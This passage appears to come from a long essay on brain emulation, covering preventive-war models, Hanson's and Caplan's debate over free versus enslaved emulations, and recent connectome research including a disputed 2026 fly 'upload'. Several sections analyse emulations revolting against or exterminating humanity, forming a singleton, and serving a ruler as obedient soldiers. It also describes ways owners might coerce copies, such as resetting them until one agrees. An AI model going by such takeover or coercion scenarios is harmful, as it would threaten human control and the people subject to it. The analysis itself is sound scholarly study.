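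Fear of such a disaster could make a country attack even a project whose owners it trusts. In the example where the loss from war is 0.7, Norland can get up to 1.0 from peace and 0.9 from war. Suppose Sudland's project has a 15% chance of destroying both countries before Norland receives anything. Peace is then worth at most 0.85, so Norland attacks. Emulations of sane and well-known people should worry Norland less than an AI nobody understands, but developers in a hurry might alter the emulations until nobody understood them either.

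A treaty would have political opponents at home as well. Shulman and Armstrong noted that AI research promises better health and greater wealth, and voters may not want to give these up because of a danger that seems remote. They thought countries that gained a decisive advantage from early AI systems might later use those systems to enforce safety rules and "go slow" on the next steps. That might prevent accidents, but it would not reassure a rival who fears that someone else will gain the decisive advantage.

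### An attacker that accepts 90% losses

Losses that would deter an ordinary country might not deter a superorganism, whose members accept deletion for the group's aims. In his 2010 paper, Shulman imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by superorganisms and the other by individuals who care about their own survival. Either power could completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Shulman called such an attack a "preemptive strike", although neither power in his example faces an imminent attack.

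If the self-concerned individuals attacked, each would face a 90% chance of death. The superorganisms could regard the same losses as no worse than the deletions they accept every day. Shulman assumed that the superorganisms could quickly replace their dead by building new hardware from "the spoils of war".

In the model, the two populations weigh the harm from the same war very differently. Suppose the self-concerned country puts the harm at 1.8 out of a total stake of 2. Even certain victory is then worth only 0.2 to it, so almost any offer will keep it at peace. If the superorganisms put the harm at 0.3, certain victory is worth 1.7 to them.

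But Shulman expected superorganisms to make their country grow faster, and a country that is growing faster can usually wait. If the superorganisms are certain to win whether they attack now or later, waiting is also worth up to 1.7, because their frightened neighbour will offer them the whole revenue now and 0.7 of it later. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that the standard models, including Fearon's and Powell's, predict that rising states will avoid war for this reason. But they also point out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

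The neighbour has more reason to attack early. Once it faces millions of soldiers who don't mind dying, its threat of retaliation will no longer protect it. Its best chance may be to attack while the other country is running only its first few emulations, before the superorganisms can build an arsenal.

Shulman's example also depends on enough hardware surviving. Retaliation that killed 90% of the emulations would do so mainly by destroying their computers, so the survivors would have to increase their hardware tenfold, or by 3.3 doublings, to recover. That would take about 13 weeks at four weeks per doubling, or about five years at 18 months per doubling. Both figures are optimistic, because the bombs would also hit power stations and chip factories.

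The winners may also gain little. If the first strike completely destroys the other country, few computers will be left to capture. The winners would get land, minerals and freedom from one rival. During the months or years when they had only a tenth of their strength, any third country could destroy them. A superorganism that thinks about its long-term interests would take this into account, however little its members fear deletion.

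Saved states are a smaller problem for the attackers. At 10,000 terabytes per emulation, a clan with 5,000 kinds of trained worker could store one copy of each kind in 50 million terabytes and keep duplicates of the archive in several bunkers. A country of 50 million different individuals would need 500 billion terabytes to store one copy of each person.

However, Shulman's contrast is weaker if the self-concerned country can afford that much storage. A citizen whose backup was stored in a bunker last night loses only a day of memories in the attack, provided somebody restarts her. She may have to wait years for hardware, and she has to trust the survivors to restart her instead of making more copies of themselves. Members of a superorganism don't care which copy is restarted. Their willingness to accept losses therefore matters most when storage is expensive or survivors can't trust each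 other.

Biological humans would have no saved states. If a million of them still lived in the attackers' country, the superorganisms could be indifferent to the war only if they were also indifferent to their human neighbours.

### Stolen computers

Fearon's puzzle exists because war destroys things, but an attacker who breaks into computers over a network may destroy very little. He could delete the emulations running there and start his own on the undamaged hardware.

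In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) linked the danger of emulation to the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. They thought emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in processing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processing time were easy to steal.

Stolen computers are unusually useful to an attacker that has emulations. Unlike a captured tank, which needs a trained crew, a captured computer can run as many trained soldiers as fit on it. Suppose Norland and Sudland each have computers for a million emulations, and Norland takes over a fifth of Sudland's. Norland can now run 1.2 million emulations and Sudland only 800,000. With 50% more emulations than Sudland, Norland can assign more of them to find the next weakness in Sudland's defences. Sudland can foresee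 this, so it has a reason to break into Norland's computers first.

Theft also lowers the cost of attacking. At a war cost of 0.7, Norland preferred peace. If it can take Sudland's computers at a cost of 0.05, with the same chances of success (0.8 now and 0.1 later), attacking now is worth 1.55 and waiting is worth at most 1.05. A failed break-in may lose Norland so little that it can try again the next day. Sudland could disconnect its computers from the outside world, but its emulated lawyers would then earn little because they couldn't receive or return contracts.

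Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that openness would make emulation safer if people can keep their computers secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable.

Suppose first that computers are secure. If researchers publish their cell models, countries with computers of their own can run emulations at about the same time. Norland and Sudland then grow at a similar pace, so neither has much reason to expect defeat next year. Governments can also follow the research in journals instead of guessing what happens in a secret laboratory.

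If computers are easy to steal, publishing emulation software also helps thieves. A criminal gang that has taken over a million computers can't do much with them unless it knows how to run a mind on them. Once the software is public, the gang can run an army of emulations, and a small state with skilled hackers might become a great power without building any data centres. Secrecy would at least limit the number of groups that could do this.

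Eckersley and Sandberg see some arguments that computers can be secure, and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free software. Following this advice early is risky because nobody can withdraw software once it is published, while a government that keeps it secret can still publish it later if computers turn out to be secure. But even a few years of secrecy may frighten a rival into attacking.

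### A few very large targets

In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, the risk researcher Seth Baum discussed Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which proposes that emulations might all live in a few giant cities. Baum objected that a few large bombs could then wipe them all out. He thought this danger might outweigh any help emulations could give against threats such as global warming, though he found the balance hard to judge.

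Fast emulations would have a good reason to live close together because, as Hanson observed in 1994, communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger to them. A message takes about 30 milliseconds to travel through 3,000 kilometres of optical fibre and back, which would feel like half a minute to an emulation that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human. Teams that talk all day would therefore prefer to share a building. Hanson also imagined emulations with bodies about seven millimetres tall, billions of whom could live and work in a single high-rise. Generals would prefer to spread emulations out, but the faster the emulations think, the more productivity they would lose by living apart.

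When both sides live in a few buildings, whoever strikes first may win. Suppose neither country is growing, but each wins with probability 0.9 if it strikes first and 0.1 if the other does. With a war cost of 0.2, attacking is worth 1.6 and waiting at most 1.0, so both have a reason to attack. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) credit Powell with the insight that a first-strike advantage works like a large, rapid shift in power. A pre-emptive attack therefore follows the same logic as a preventive one, though the two countries have days instead of months to find a way to avoid war.

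Norland's voters might also consider a data centre a more acceptable target than a town. If they think of emulations as software, they may see an attack that deletes a million of them and kills a dozen guards as sabotage. Sudland might regard it as a million murders and retaliate accordingly. Norland's government would then have started a much more destructive war than it had planned.

Bombing the computers may also gain Norland very little time. If Sudland keeps its saved states and cell models in a mountain and can buy new hardware, it will recover by the second period. The attack then wins the gas revenue for only one period, so it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, less than the 1.0 that Sudland could offer for peace. To gain more, Norland would have to destroy the archive, capture the engineers or occupy the country, and each costs far more than bombing a building.

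Sudland can therefore protect itself by spreading out its computers and storing its saved states in several places. It has to do this before the first warning of a crisis, since sending even one emulation over a network could take months.

### Hanson's case for peace

Hanson was much less worried about war in his 1994 essay. An emulated soldier with a recent saved state need not fear death. If she were killed, her commander would lose her body and hardware but keep her skills and experience. Hanson saw this as another case of cheaper labour. He thought it had little bearing on the questions that usually matter in war, such as whether attack is cheaper than defence and whether armies can grow faster than economies. His only exceptions were general upheaval and the speed of the transition.

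He is right that copying soldiers doesn't by itself favour attackers. If all countries got emulations at the same time, their armies might grow together and leave the balance of power about where it was. But the speed of the transition is a very large exception, because in Fearon's and Powell's theory, how fast power shifts can decide whether two countries reach a bargain or fight. He was writing a year before Fearon's article appeared.

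Hanson also considered whether emulations might refuse to repay their loans and take over by force. He compared this to short people killing all the tall people. Short people don't do this, partly because the killing might spread to other groups, such as blond people, and partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups who live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or between slaves and their owners.

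He concluded that the best way to keep the peace was to integrate emulations as fully as possible, so that they lived and worked with ordinary people and lent and traded through the same institutions. He advised against banishing them to space or the seas, treating them as property, or taxing them especially heavily. His own proposed tax on emulations to help displaced workers would therefore have to be moderate.

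The comparison with short people fits a mixed population of emulations better than it fits a large clan of copies. Short people are strangers to one another and disagree about almost everything, so they would struggle to organise a massacre. A million copies of one person could plan together more easily, and they would have less reason to fear that their allies would turn on them next. Friendships with humans might still restrain them, but a government that resets its soldiers every evening would erase any friendships formed that day.

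Integration within one country doesn't remove the danger from abroad either. Norland and Sudland are neighbouring nations, and Hanson counted such neighbours among the groups likely to fight. Economic ties could help if they gave Norland some guarantee of Sudland's promises. Suppose Sudland runs half its emulations on computers in Norland. If Sudland later stops sharing the gas revenue, Norland can switch them off. If this threat secures Norland 0.5 in the second period, peace is worth up to 1.5, and Norland no longer gains by attacking. But Sudland would have to accept the risk that Norland would seize the computers. Shares in Sudland's firms would be a weaker guarantee, because Sudland could refuse to pay the dividends.

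Many of these conditions also apply to other kinds of copyable worker. Burdette and Demelash later set out a framework for AI in general in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The newsletter Import AI quotes the version published by RAND, a research organisation. According to the framework, attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the country that gets there first to keep its lead. The conditions for emulations are as follows.

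| Condition | Attack is more likely if | Attack is less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of growth | the rising country doubles its strength before governments can agree terms | the shift takes years and governments can keep revising their bargain |
| Length of the lead | rivals expect permanent exclusion | rivals expect to catch up |
| Secrecy | rivals suspect a project and cannot check | inspectors can rule a project out, or countries have agreed what to do if they find one |
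| Speed of decisions | human leaders fear they will react too late and authorise strikes in advance | leaders have time to check warnings and negotiate |
| Risk of accidents | rivals fear that a rushed project will destroy everyone | the project accepts outside safety checks |
| Location of hardware | most emulations run in a few known places | computers and saved states are far apart |
| Effect of a strike | it would end the project for good | the project could soon rebuild |
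| Cost to the attacker | its members accept deletion and it can replace its hardware quickly | retaliation would destroy factories, or people who have no saved state |
| Computer security | attackers can steal processing time cheaply | owners can protect their computers |
| Publication of methods | computers are insecure, so thieves can use the methods too | computers are secure, so many countries can start together |
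| Ties between the sides | emulations live apart or their owners treat them as property | the rising country has hardware in its rival's territory that it would lose by breaking its promises |

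## 2014–2016: Competing clans, or workers owned by others

Hanson's advice to keep the peace by integrating emulations assumes that they can work, lend and trade on their own account. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* described a world of such workers. His critics mostly granted, for the sake of argument, that emulations could do the work, but some doubted that they would be free.

### A few hundred people, billions of copies

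In a talk about the book, Hanson repeated his 2012 guess that most emulations would be copies of a few hundred people. Employers could choose from seven to ten billion people, so he expected the typical emulation to be as exceptional as a Nobel laureate or an Olympic champion is today. If a trillion emulations were copied from 300 people, the average clan of copies would have more than three billion members.

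Hanson calls clans a natural unit for finance, legal liability and political representation, in a passage that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Book Review*. He expects clan members to trust each other more than relatives do, and lenders could make use of that trust. Hanson had suggested in 1994 that a lender might refuse credit to every copy in a clan if one of them had deliberately defaulted, or might lend only to the clan as a whole. If a clan of a million copies borrows on such terms and one member's default adds a cent an hour to everyone's repayments, the clan loses 10,000 dollars an hour, so the other members have a good reason to monitor her.

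Hanson also thought that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes, though a large clan would easily find someone to represent it in a legislature. If each of 300 clans has one vote, a majority takes 151 clans. If each copy has one vote, it may take far fewer. Suppose the second-largest clan is half as large as the largest, the third is a third as large, and so on. The 13 largest clans, whose members are all copies of just 13 people, can then outvote the other 287.

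Clans could bargain over secrets by copying their negotiators. Hanson's example is a president who wants to invade a country but can't reveal her reasons. She and a doubtful citizen each send a copy into a sealed computer, where the president's copy explains the reasons. The only thing that leaves the computer is a yes or no from the citizen's copy. The citizen can trust the answer because it comes from a recent copy of herself. But that copy can't check anything outside the computer, so the president's copy could deceive her with forged documents.

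In the book, Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every month, 18 times as fast as in his earlier growth model. One of his arguments is that factories and machine shops today take about one to three months to make machines worth as much as the ones they contain. Another is that growth has sped up before. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers and every 1,000 years among farmers, and it now doubles about every 15 years. He estimates that another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. With these rounded figures, I get three weeks to almost three months.

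Caplan, in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He expected zoning laws, scarce natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to prevent it, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have said the same before farming and before industry, and that his book is about what happens once the obstacles are gone. But two earlier jumps in growth are very little evidence for the size of a third.

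Humans would own all the capital at the start, and they would all have to retire at once. If a retiree's investments grew as fast as the economy, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. People who owned nothing and had no insurance would starve. Hanson expects the human share of income to fall slowly. Suppose emulations begin with 1% of all wealth and double it every four weeks, while humans, who spend more, double theirs every five. Emulations would own about 6% after one year and 27% after two, when Hanson expects this era to end.

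### A world with nobody in charge

Hanson assumed a world of competing clans and firms with no ruler, rather than deriving it from anything else in the book. He based his forecast on supply and demand, which, as he told his audience, implicitly assumes many buyers and sellers, not much regulation and nobody in charge.

He does think the premise is realistic. Alexander quotes him likening the idea of one laboratory's AI suddenly taking over the world to the plot of a super-villain comic book. Alexander found this unfair because he thought a sudden leap in machine intelligence was no weirder than a civilisation passing from humans to emulations within a year or two.

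Some of Hanson's own predictions also fit badly with a world that no one controls. One is that most emulations might live in a few giant cities. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan quoted a passage in which cities and nations merge until only a few huge nations matter. He replied that nations would not merge so quickly, and that free-trade zones were more likely.

One city might dominate without any merger. If two equally large cities adopt emulations six months apart, and each then doubles in size every month, the first will be 64 times as large as the second by the time the second begins. Hanson made a similar point against Caplan's argument about bottlenecks, asking whether governments would really leave the obstacles in place when removing them might quickly allow a city or nation to dominate the world. If the prospect of dominance is a good reason to expect fast growth, it is also a reason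 to doubt that many independent powers would survive that growth.

Bostrom took this possibility more seriously in *Superintelligence* (2014), which has a chapter on multipolar outcomes, in which many independent powers remain after the arrival of intelligent machines. He argued that such a world could later become a singleton. One power might gain a decisive lead from a second leap in technology, groups of loyal copies might outgrow everyone else, or the competitors might unite by treaty. The typical emulation in Hanson's book thinks a thousand times as fast as a human, so the two years he describes would give emulations the equivalent of two thousand years to form a singleton.

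### Caplan's docile slaves

Competition between clans also depends on clans owning themselves. Caplan predicted that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves with little human personality. Hanson complained that Caplan had not explained why, and in July 2016 Caplan answered with a five-step argument.

Caplan first argued that emulations would get little sympathy, because most people would not see them as human and the law would not treat them as such. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in, so they would choose in their own interest. Morality and law aside, he thought the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves was that owners don't know how much each worker can do, and copying would remove that ignorance. Finally, he saw no reason for human control to weaken later, because treating emulations well would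 cost more as their numbers grew, and workers bred for docility would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

The most original step in the argument is about information. Suppose a plantation owner threatens to kill every slave who produces less than the best tenth do. He would have to kill nine-tenths of his workforce or admit that he was bluffing. An owner of emulated lawyers could give 50 copies of one lawyer a life-or-death reason to work as fast as possible, and find that each reads 14 contracts a day. He could then demand 14 from every other copy of that lawyer, and since they can all do it, he would rarely have to carry out the threat.

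The test works less well if quality matters. A frightened lawyer can read 14 contracts and miss the clause that ruins the client. To catch the mistake, the owner has to pay somebody to read the contracts again. Another copy of the same lawyer may miss the same clause.

Hanson mainly replied that fear is a poor motivator for complex work. He had never claimed that emulations would not be slaves, only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be. He argued that threats of pain help mainly with routine physical labour, while emulations are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not motivated by pain. Caplan answered in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that the research Hanson relied on covers workers who are free to quit. His counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, feared execution and quickly built a bomb.

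The Soviet bomb shows that frightened people can do difficult science, but not that they do it better than free people. The Soviet programme also had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Caplan accepted that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was usually unproductive, but he put this down to the camps' purpose of crushing enemies.

Caplan's prediction does not depend much on terror. *Robin's Turing Test* argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend anything on frightening them. Caplan expected people to treat emulations worse than they treat animals, more like characters in a video game. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson objected that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and asked Caplan to name any workers who were. But an owner could tolerate a lot of personality in an emulation that didn't tend to refuse orders.

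### What history says about slavery

Hanson read the economics of slavery after Caplan told him to. In *The Future of Slavery*, he treats a person's pain, actions and income as three things that someone can own separately. Under full control, the owner has all three and uses pain to force particular actions, as on a galley or a cotton plantation. Under mixed control, the owner rarely uses pain and lets the slave make some decisions and keep some income. This was more common for complex jobs and for slaves who could easily sabotage the work or escape. Under debt, the worker owes money but mostly chooses her own job and home. Owners could also sell people their freedom, often on credit.

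Hanson concluded that full control suits only a few jobs in a complex economy. He thought debt should be good enough for the rest, because slavery hurts motivation. He found that stronger states, better credit markets, more complex jobs and workers' greater opportunities for sabotage work against slavery today, and he expected many of these trends to continue. The only opposing factors he could think of were easier monitoring and fewer chances to escape.

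Hanson's historical figures need some caution. He wrote that slaves made up about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some statements in the review are wrong. The 1860 census counted almost 4 million slaves among about 12 million people in the slave states, or roughly a third. Hanson also found no data on what buyers paid for docility, but he found that they paid more for a slave with a guarantee against running away, which is close to paying for docility.

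Slaves have been a minority in most societies partly because owners had to capture them or raise them from birth, and Hanson noted that most slave populations shrank unless wars replenished them. Copying emulations removes this limit. Hanson acknowledged that if slavery is legal and even one productive emulation is enslaved, copies of her could fill every slave job in the economy.

This weakens another of his arguments. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson pointed out that the first scans would destroy the original brain. Unless somebody kills people to scan them, the first emulations must be volunteers, and nobody volunteers to become a slave. But decent treatment of a few hundred volunteers doesn't protect the one whose owner breaks his promise. Some of the people scanned first may also be unable to bargain over who will own the computer that runs them. In 1994, Hanson suggested that many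 of the first emulations might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of later revival, if it was easier to get legal permission to experiment on their brains.

### Drugs and reward switches

Hanson's book allows for crude changes to emulated minds, such as suppressing sexual desire. Alexander feared that employers would go much further. They could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to one part of the brain, without bodily side effects, and raise the dose whenever a worker's mind wandered. They might also control her reward centre, the part of the brain that produces pleasure. He argued that a worker whose boss controlled it would be much more abject than a slave.

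In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive. He argued that people who take breaks get more done, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that workers who attend only to their immediate task lose out to colleagues who also build relationships. He added that Alexander, who had a demanding job and still wrote long essays, was the sort of person an emulation economy would want to copy as he was.

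This is a good reply for most office work, but it doesn't address jobs where the employer cares more about control than initiative, such as guarding a prison. The switch might also be hard to build. In his talk, Hanson assumed that people could run, stop, copy or erase an emulation, or change her speed, but would not know how to edit her. Alexander's scenario requires engineers to find a reward centre in the model and adjust it without damaging the rest of the mind. They might manage this long before they understood how the brain stores a memory or a political opinion, because doctors can already influence pleasure and attention with drugs and electrodes.

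### How an owner could hold an emulation

The simplest methods require no editing. One is piracy, which Hanson warned about in 1994. He thought emulations might prefer physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct when somebody breaks in, and that without strong encryption they might not dare to travel as data.

A thief can steal an emulation by copying it and leaving the original in place. Suppose the contract lawyer turns down a job with a firm that she considers dishonest. An employee of the company that hosts her then copies her state and sells it to the firm. The firm puts a thousand copies of her to work, and she may never find out.

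The copies will refuse too, at least at first, so the firm resets each one after she says no. The software may give the same answer if the conversation is identical, but the firm can change the wording, the time of day or the person making the offer. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the firm has a 63% chance of at least one yes after a thousand attempts. At an hour per attempt and 5 dollars an hour, this costs 5,000 dollars, and at a thousand times human speed it takes one hour. The firm then saves the copy who agreed and starts all its workers from her, so they all remember accepting the job.

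An owner could also deceive her about where she is. Most emulations in Hanson's book live and work in virtual reality, so whoever runs the computer supplies everything they see and hear. The lawyer might see a pleasant office, a growing bank balance and a colleague who has just retired to the seaside, none of it real. Hanson noted in 1994 that a virtual world has to reflect the real one if people are to do real work in it, which limits the deception. A lawyer who reads genuine contracts will see real dates and names, and may realise that eleven years have passed when her calendar shows three weeks.

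Her memory can mislead her as well. Hanson describes a plumber who remembers twenty years of two-hour working days. Every morning, his employer makes a thousand copies of him, and each does a two-hour job. Only one copy gets the rest of the day off and continues to the next day. Hanson's plumber knows about this and accepts it. But an owner could do the same to a worker who doesn't know, and she would tell any inspector that she has an easy life.

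An owner could keep the lawyer from getting help by controlling her speed. Gizmodo's article on Sandberg's views discusses whether emulations should have a right to live in real time so that they can deal with the outside world. If a court takes six months to hear the lawyer's complaint and her owner runs her a thousand times as fast as a human, she waits 500 years for the hearing. If he runs her at a thousandth of human speed, the wait lasts less than five hours for her, which leaves her little time to prepare.

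Hanson also warned that somebody could torture an emulation without leaving direct physical evidence. A doctor can examine a human prisoner for scars, and the prisoner can testify. But if the owner restores the lawyer to a state saved before the torture, she has neither scars nor memories of it. The only evidence would be in the computer's activity records and power use, and the owner keeps those records. The owner can't threaten her with pain she has forgotten, but he can torture one copy while another watches.

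Hanson replied to Caplan that well-designed computers could protect emulations from theft and assault, and cited operating systems with mathematically provable security. But even when a computer is secure, its owner still controls it. Thieves can't reach the lawyer if she owns the computer, but she can't get out if the firm owns it, and inspectors may be unable to get in. Chomanski seems right to treat the vulnerability of emulations more as a question about institutions than about individual ethics, because the lawyer's safety depends on who controls the hardware and who can force that person to open it.

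### What an owner gains

The case for owning workers depends on what free ones cost. In the earlier example, a lawyer's running cost is 5 dollars an hour, and it takes another 3 to pay for her copying. A free emulation keeps whatever clients pay beyond that, while an owner would take it himself. But he may have to guard her, and she may work less well. Let w be the hourly fee, r the running cost, d the cost of copying, c the cost of guarding her, and s the share of her work that is lost because she is not free. The owner's gain per hour is

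G = (w − r − d) − c − s · w

The table assumes that guarding costs 1 dollar an hour and that she does 10% less work.

| Fee per hour | What a free lawyer would keep | Cost of guarding | Value of lost work | Gain from owning her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $42 | $1 | $5.00 | $36.00 |
| $20 | $12 | $1 | $2.00 | $9.00 |
| $10 | $2 | $1 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| $9 | $1 | $1 | $0.90 | −$0.90 |

When emulated lawyers are rare and fees are high, the owner of one gains $36 an hour. Once competition drives fees down to $10, he gains nothing, and below that he would do better to free the lawyer and hire her.

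The economist Evsey Domar made a similar argument about farm labour in 1970. Where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, a free worker can demand high wages or leave to farm for himself, so landowners gain a lot from laws that tie him to the estate. Where workers are plentiful, a landowner can hire them for little more than it costs to feed a slave. When an audience member asked Hanson about emulations as property, he likewise said that slaves are most valuable when wages are high. A commenter on his slavery post called the emulation economy Domar's model "pushed to the point of absurdity". The commenter argued that if emulations earn only 0.1% more than they need to survive, guards who cost 0.1% of the wage use up the owner's entire profit.

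The same commenter noticed that an owner might avoid that cost by terrifying one emulation thoroughly, copying her, and only pretending that he would punish the copies. If breaking her costs a million dollars and a million copies each work for a thousand hours, that adds a tenth of a cent to each copy's hourly cost. If she is docile to begin with, he saves even that. With c and s both near zero, the gain from owning her rather than hiring her shrinks towards zero but never becomes a loss. A modest tax on ownership, or clients who prefer lawyers who are not enslaved, could then make slavery unprofitable.

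The temptation would therefore be greatest at the beginning, when fees are high and legislatures have not yet decided what an emulation is. It would last longer if the economy grew more slowly. If clients spend a constant amount on legal work, fees fall from 50 to 10 dollars once the supply of lawyers has grown fivefold, or doubled about 2.3 times. If the supply grows as fast as the economy, this takes about ten weeks when the economy doubles every month, three and a half years when it doubles every 18 months (Hanson's earlier figure), and 35 years at today's growth rate. Caplan's doubts about fast growth thus make his prediction of slavery more plausible, because slow growth would keep ownership profitable for decades.

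Investors could earn much of the same money through debt. While fees are 50 dollars an hour, an investor might offer to pay for a copy in return for 40 dollars an hour. After paying her running cost, the copy keeps 5 dollars an hour, which is more than the most willing lawyer in the earlier example needs. The investor doesn't have to guard her, and she has a reason to work well. Hanson may be right that most investors would prefer this arrangement, as long as courts enforce the loans.

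Competition reduces what an owner saves on wages to almost nothing, but an owner may also want obedience, and competition does not reduce the value of that. An owned soldier, unlike a free one, can't resign when her government orders her to fire on a crowd, and if she refuses, her owner can replace her with an earlier copy. Suppose an owned soldier costs a ruler 1 dollar an hour more than a free one, because she needs guards and does poorer work. An army of a million would then cost less than 9 billion dollars a year extra. Many governments could afford that, and a ruler who fears a coup might think it cheap.

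Low wages would also make it harder for free emulations to refuse. The lawyer with 2 dollars an hour to spare must keep paying for her hardware, so she can resign only if she has savings or can quickly find other work. Hanson pointed out that she could slow down, since running costs fall roughly in proportion to speed. If she has saved 1,000 dollars and paid off her loan, she can run at full speed for 200 hours, or at a hundredth of that speed for more than two years. She would still experience only 200 hours, but she could stay alive while waiting for a better employer. This works only if she can choose another host, which a free soldier who resigns can't do if the government owns all the computers.

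### Suffering, revolt and rule without consent

Whether slavery would make emulations suffer depends on whether they feel anything and on how their owners control them. Caplan doesn't think they would be conscious, so he considers the future he predicts a great outcome, with humans fabulously rich and the workers feeling no pain. If he is wrong about consciousness, terrorised copies would suffer terribly. Docile ones might be quite content, although somebody would have chosen them because they don't object to their treatment.

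A revolt would threaten the humans instead. Hanson again hoped that shared institutions would keep the peace, since robbing human retirees would make everyone else's property less secure. Caplan replied that even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of robbing humanity, the chance would be about 40% per calendar year, because emulations live so fast. His figure assumes about 100 generations a year. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed, with 25 years per generation, would go through 40 generations a year, which lowers the chance to 18%. Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson, in a debate that October, put the chance that emulations exterminate mankind within a year at 30%. Hanson commented that he had meant to say "at most" 30%, but this figure, like the others, is a guess.

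Slavery would undermine Hanson's reason for hope, because slaves who own nothing, unlike emulations with a little property, have nothing to lose if property law collapses. This fits his 1994 advice against treating emulations as property. Caplan answers that docile slaves don't rebel, and he would probably be right if owners could reliably select for docility.

But docile workers would make it easier for one ruler to govern without anyone's consent. If a dictator owns soldiers and officials who never rebel against their owner, the humans he rules can't hope that they will change sides. The danger is the same whether or not emulations are conscious, because an unconscious army could keep him in power just as well.

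## 2019–2026: Digital minds, slow emulation research and AI workers

By late 2026, a firm could rent software that does some kinds of skilled work and run as many copies as it could pay for. None of this software is an emulation. Neuroscientists have mapped the brain of an adult fruit fly cell by cell, but they have mapped less than a millionth of a human brain.

### From a fly's brain to a human's

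A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. For decades, the only complete one for an adult animal came from a worm with about 300 neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented one for the brain of a female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the cells through electron microscope images, and scientists and volunteers corrected its mistakes.

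In 1979, Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for, say, the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close for one mouse. The mouse watched film clips while a microscope recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons. Technicians then worked around the clock for 12 days to cut the same tissue into almost 28,000 slices, which five electron microscopes imaged over about six months. The images contain more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, though people have checked only some of the cells.

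That sample is about 0.2% of a mouse's brain. At the same pace, the five microscopes would need 250 years for a whole mouse brain and about 700,000 years for a human one. Newer machines are faster, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe a method that swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve its synapses. They estimate that the largest human sample so far is 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

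Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron to bring the total down to about $1 billion.

Recording what neurons do is harder still, because the brain has to be alive. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to tell them apart. In mice, the largest recording covers about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain. Recordings of single neurons in humans come only from patients and cover only tiny areas of the brain.

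Zanichelli and colleagues expect mapping to stay ahead of recording. Laboratories could take as long as they needed to map a dead human brain, but they would have to infer how its cells behaved from their appearance, which nobody can yet do reliably. Computers may be less of an obstacle. A single modern chip can already calculate fast enough to run a mouse brain made of simplified neurons, but it lacks the memory. If simplified neurons are enough, cell models may well arrive last, which would create a hardware overhang.

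Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so one rich backer could change the field's pace considerably.

### The fly that a start-up said it had uploaded

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, who runs the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced on X that his company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon's video shows a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats.

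Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the fly works. Eon had connected an existing model of the fly brain, based on the published connectome, to an existing simulated body. Taste or dust in the virtual world activates sensory neurons in the brain model. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain and translates their activity into instructions such as "walk", "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The company acknowledged that its model largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

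Neuroscientists objected that the simulated body produced most of the behavior. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn such commands into steps. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* pointed out that Eon simulated none of these neurons. A programmer could replace the whole brain model with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) and get much the same video.

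The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* added that such a body could turn even random signals into fly-like behaviour. The foundation, which works on ways to validate emulations, wants researchers to check whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's. In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), the machine learning professor Aran Nayebi said Eon was "not even close" to capturing the fly's full brain. Andregg stood by his claim but said there were different levels of uploading.

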